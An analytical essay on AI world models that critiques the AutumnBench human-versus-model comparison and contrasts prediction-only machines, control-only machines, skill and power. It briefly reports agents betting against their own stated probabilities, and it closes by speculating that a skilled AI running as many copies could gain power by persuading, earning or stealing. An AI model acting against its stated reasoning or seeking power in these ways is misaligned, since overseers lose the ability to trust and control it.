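*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests prediction and control on the same systems. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small worlds, each a grid of coloured squares with its own hidden rules. Some resemble simple video games, and others simulate things like growing plants. In 17 of the 43 worlds, the same action can have different results.

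A player first explores a world without any goal or reward. She can press arrow keys, click on squares, wait, or reset the world to its starting state, and she decides when to stop. The examiner then turns the world into a test:

$$\tau(\mathcal M,\xi)=(\mathcal M',R,H)$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the original world and *ξ* is a choice of details, such as which squares to hide. The rule *τ* turns these into a modified world $\mathcal M'$, a scoring rule *R* and a number of steps *H*. Each world comes with three kinds of test, which makes 129 problems:

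- In prediction, the player watches a sequence with some parts hidden and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- In change detection, one of the rules changes while she plays, and she has to say when. She gets partial credit for a late answer and none for one that is too early.
- In planning, she has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, and can no longer reset the world.

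Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and tested five models from 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. They report that humans beat all five models in every world and on all three kinds of test.

However, about 20 people attempted each problem, while each model got only one attempt. The human score is the 80th percentile of those people's results, not the result of an average person. If five of the 20 solve a planning problem and the rest fail, the human score is a full mark. Suppose that everyone has a 40 percent chance of solving each problem, independently. Each person would then solve about 40 percent of the problems, but the combined human score would be about 95 percent.

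Warrier and colleagues chose the 80th percentile because many online volunteers don't try very hard, and they wanted to represent an engaged person. That is a reasonable aim, but no single participant achieved the composite's score. The conditions also differed, since people saw coloured pictures that moved in real time, while the models read grids of colour names and had no time limit.

The differences in how people and models explored are more informative. Resets and waiting each made up about an eighth of people's distinct actions, but together they made up less than 7 percent of every model's. Claude never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as a scientist repeats an experiment with one thing changed. The models did this much less. The models also tended to stick to the rules they had inferred while exploring,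 even after noticing evidence against them. These habits would hurt both prediction and planning, since both depend on learning the right rules.

The models are now too old for their scores to be much evidence about current systems. The design is still useful, but each person solved five problems of the same kind. Nobody did both prediction and planning, so the results can't show whether people who are good at one are also good at the other.

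### A machine that only predicts

Imagine a machine that gives the best possible probabilities for any question about what will happen, or what would happen after a stated action, but never suggests or takes actions. It could warn a town about a flood as early as anyone could know of it, and predict without a trial which of a drug company's 500 compounds would work.

A health minister could also use a perfect forecaster to choose a vaccination plan, by listing plans and asking what each would achieve. If she lists *n* plans at random from all those she might have thought of, the best will on average be better than a share *n*/(*n* + 1) of them. Nine plans would on average get her into the top tenth and 99 into the top hundredth, but finding a plan as good as the best in a million would take about a million questions. The forecaster could therefore quickly make an ordinary minister good, but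 making her extraordinary would also require a program that generates plans, which is part of control.

The machine would be little help to a pilot in a gust of wind, who has no time to ask it anything, and no help to a minister who ignored its answers.

Some real AI systems seem to have that last problem. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, had 56 agents bet on the football World Cup and record their own probabilities for each match. It reports that agents bet against the outcome their reasoning most supported in 24 percent of cases. Such a bet can be sensible. An agent that gives the favourite a 60 percent chance should bet against it if the market price implies 75 percent. Stronger evidence is that 68 percent of the agents would have made more money by sizing their bets according to their own probabilities. But this figure comes from a press release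 and covers 103 matches. All the agents bet on the same matches, so a few surprising results could have affected many of them at once.

### A machine that only controls

Suppose a machine runs a national electricity grid better than any team of engineers. It can meet any target its operators set, such as the lowest cost, the lowest emissions or the fewest power cuts, even during a heatwave or after the sudden loss of a power station.

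Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests that if such a machine can reach many long, multi-step goals on the grid, its choices must reveal a fairly accurate model of how the grid works. "Only control" must therefore mean that it knows only about the grid, or that it can't express what it knows as forecasts. It couldn't tell the health minister anything about an epidemic. It might not even be able to tell the energy minister whether to build another power station, because that depends on future demand and politics, which its sensors don't record.

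If the operators connected the grid to a neighbouring country's, the machine might have to relearn parts of its job and could cause blackouts in the meantime. The predictor could describe the effects of the new connection in advance, but someone would have to act on its forecasts to keep the power on.

Neither machine is a superintelligence by either definition. But the grid controller could do far more damage than its narrow skills suggest, because a whole country depends on the grid.

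### Skill and power

A weak chess player who starts with an extra queen can beat a stronger one. The extra queen gives her more power over the game without making her a better player. Similarly, an average manager with £100 million will probably build a better hospital wing than a brilliant one with £1 million. To compare skill at control, an examiner has to give both sides the same resources, information and permitted actions.

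The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he describes being told that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, and adds that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel argues that power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate. A president's orders take effect because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, however well or badly he plans. Richard Trevithick, by contrast, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor.

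The definition still works if one holds resources constant. A test of Stalin's skill would put him in an ordinary office job, with no party, police or army, and see how far he got. He might still have done well, because winning allies is a skill, and he did rise to power from a poor background. The distinction between skill and power therefore differs from the one between science and politics, because persuasiveness is part of skill at control, while already holding political office is a resource.

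Skilled forecasters can also gain resources. The Hindustan Times reports that one of the developers behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so luck probably played a large part. Other good forecasters have made far less. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, had gained 6 percent on $100,000 since June.

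Patel concludes that automated firms are more likely to outcompete people through ordinary business than a single AI is to outthink everyone. A reader replied that one AI could run as thousands of nearly identical, cooperating copies, and could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's understanding of people. Patel's human examples don't rule this out, since no physicist can copy himself or hire a thousand people who share his aims. But the copies need computers, electricity and permission to act, and at first people control all three. The power a skilled machine could gain therefore depends partly on how well it can persuade, earn or steal, and on how carefully people guard what it needs.
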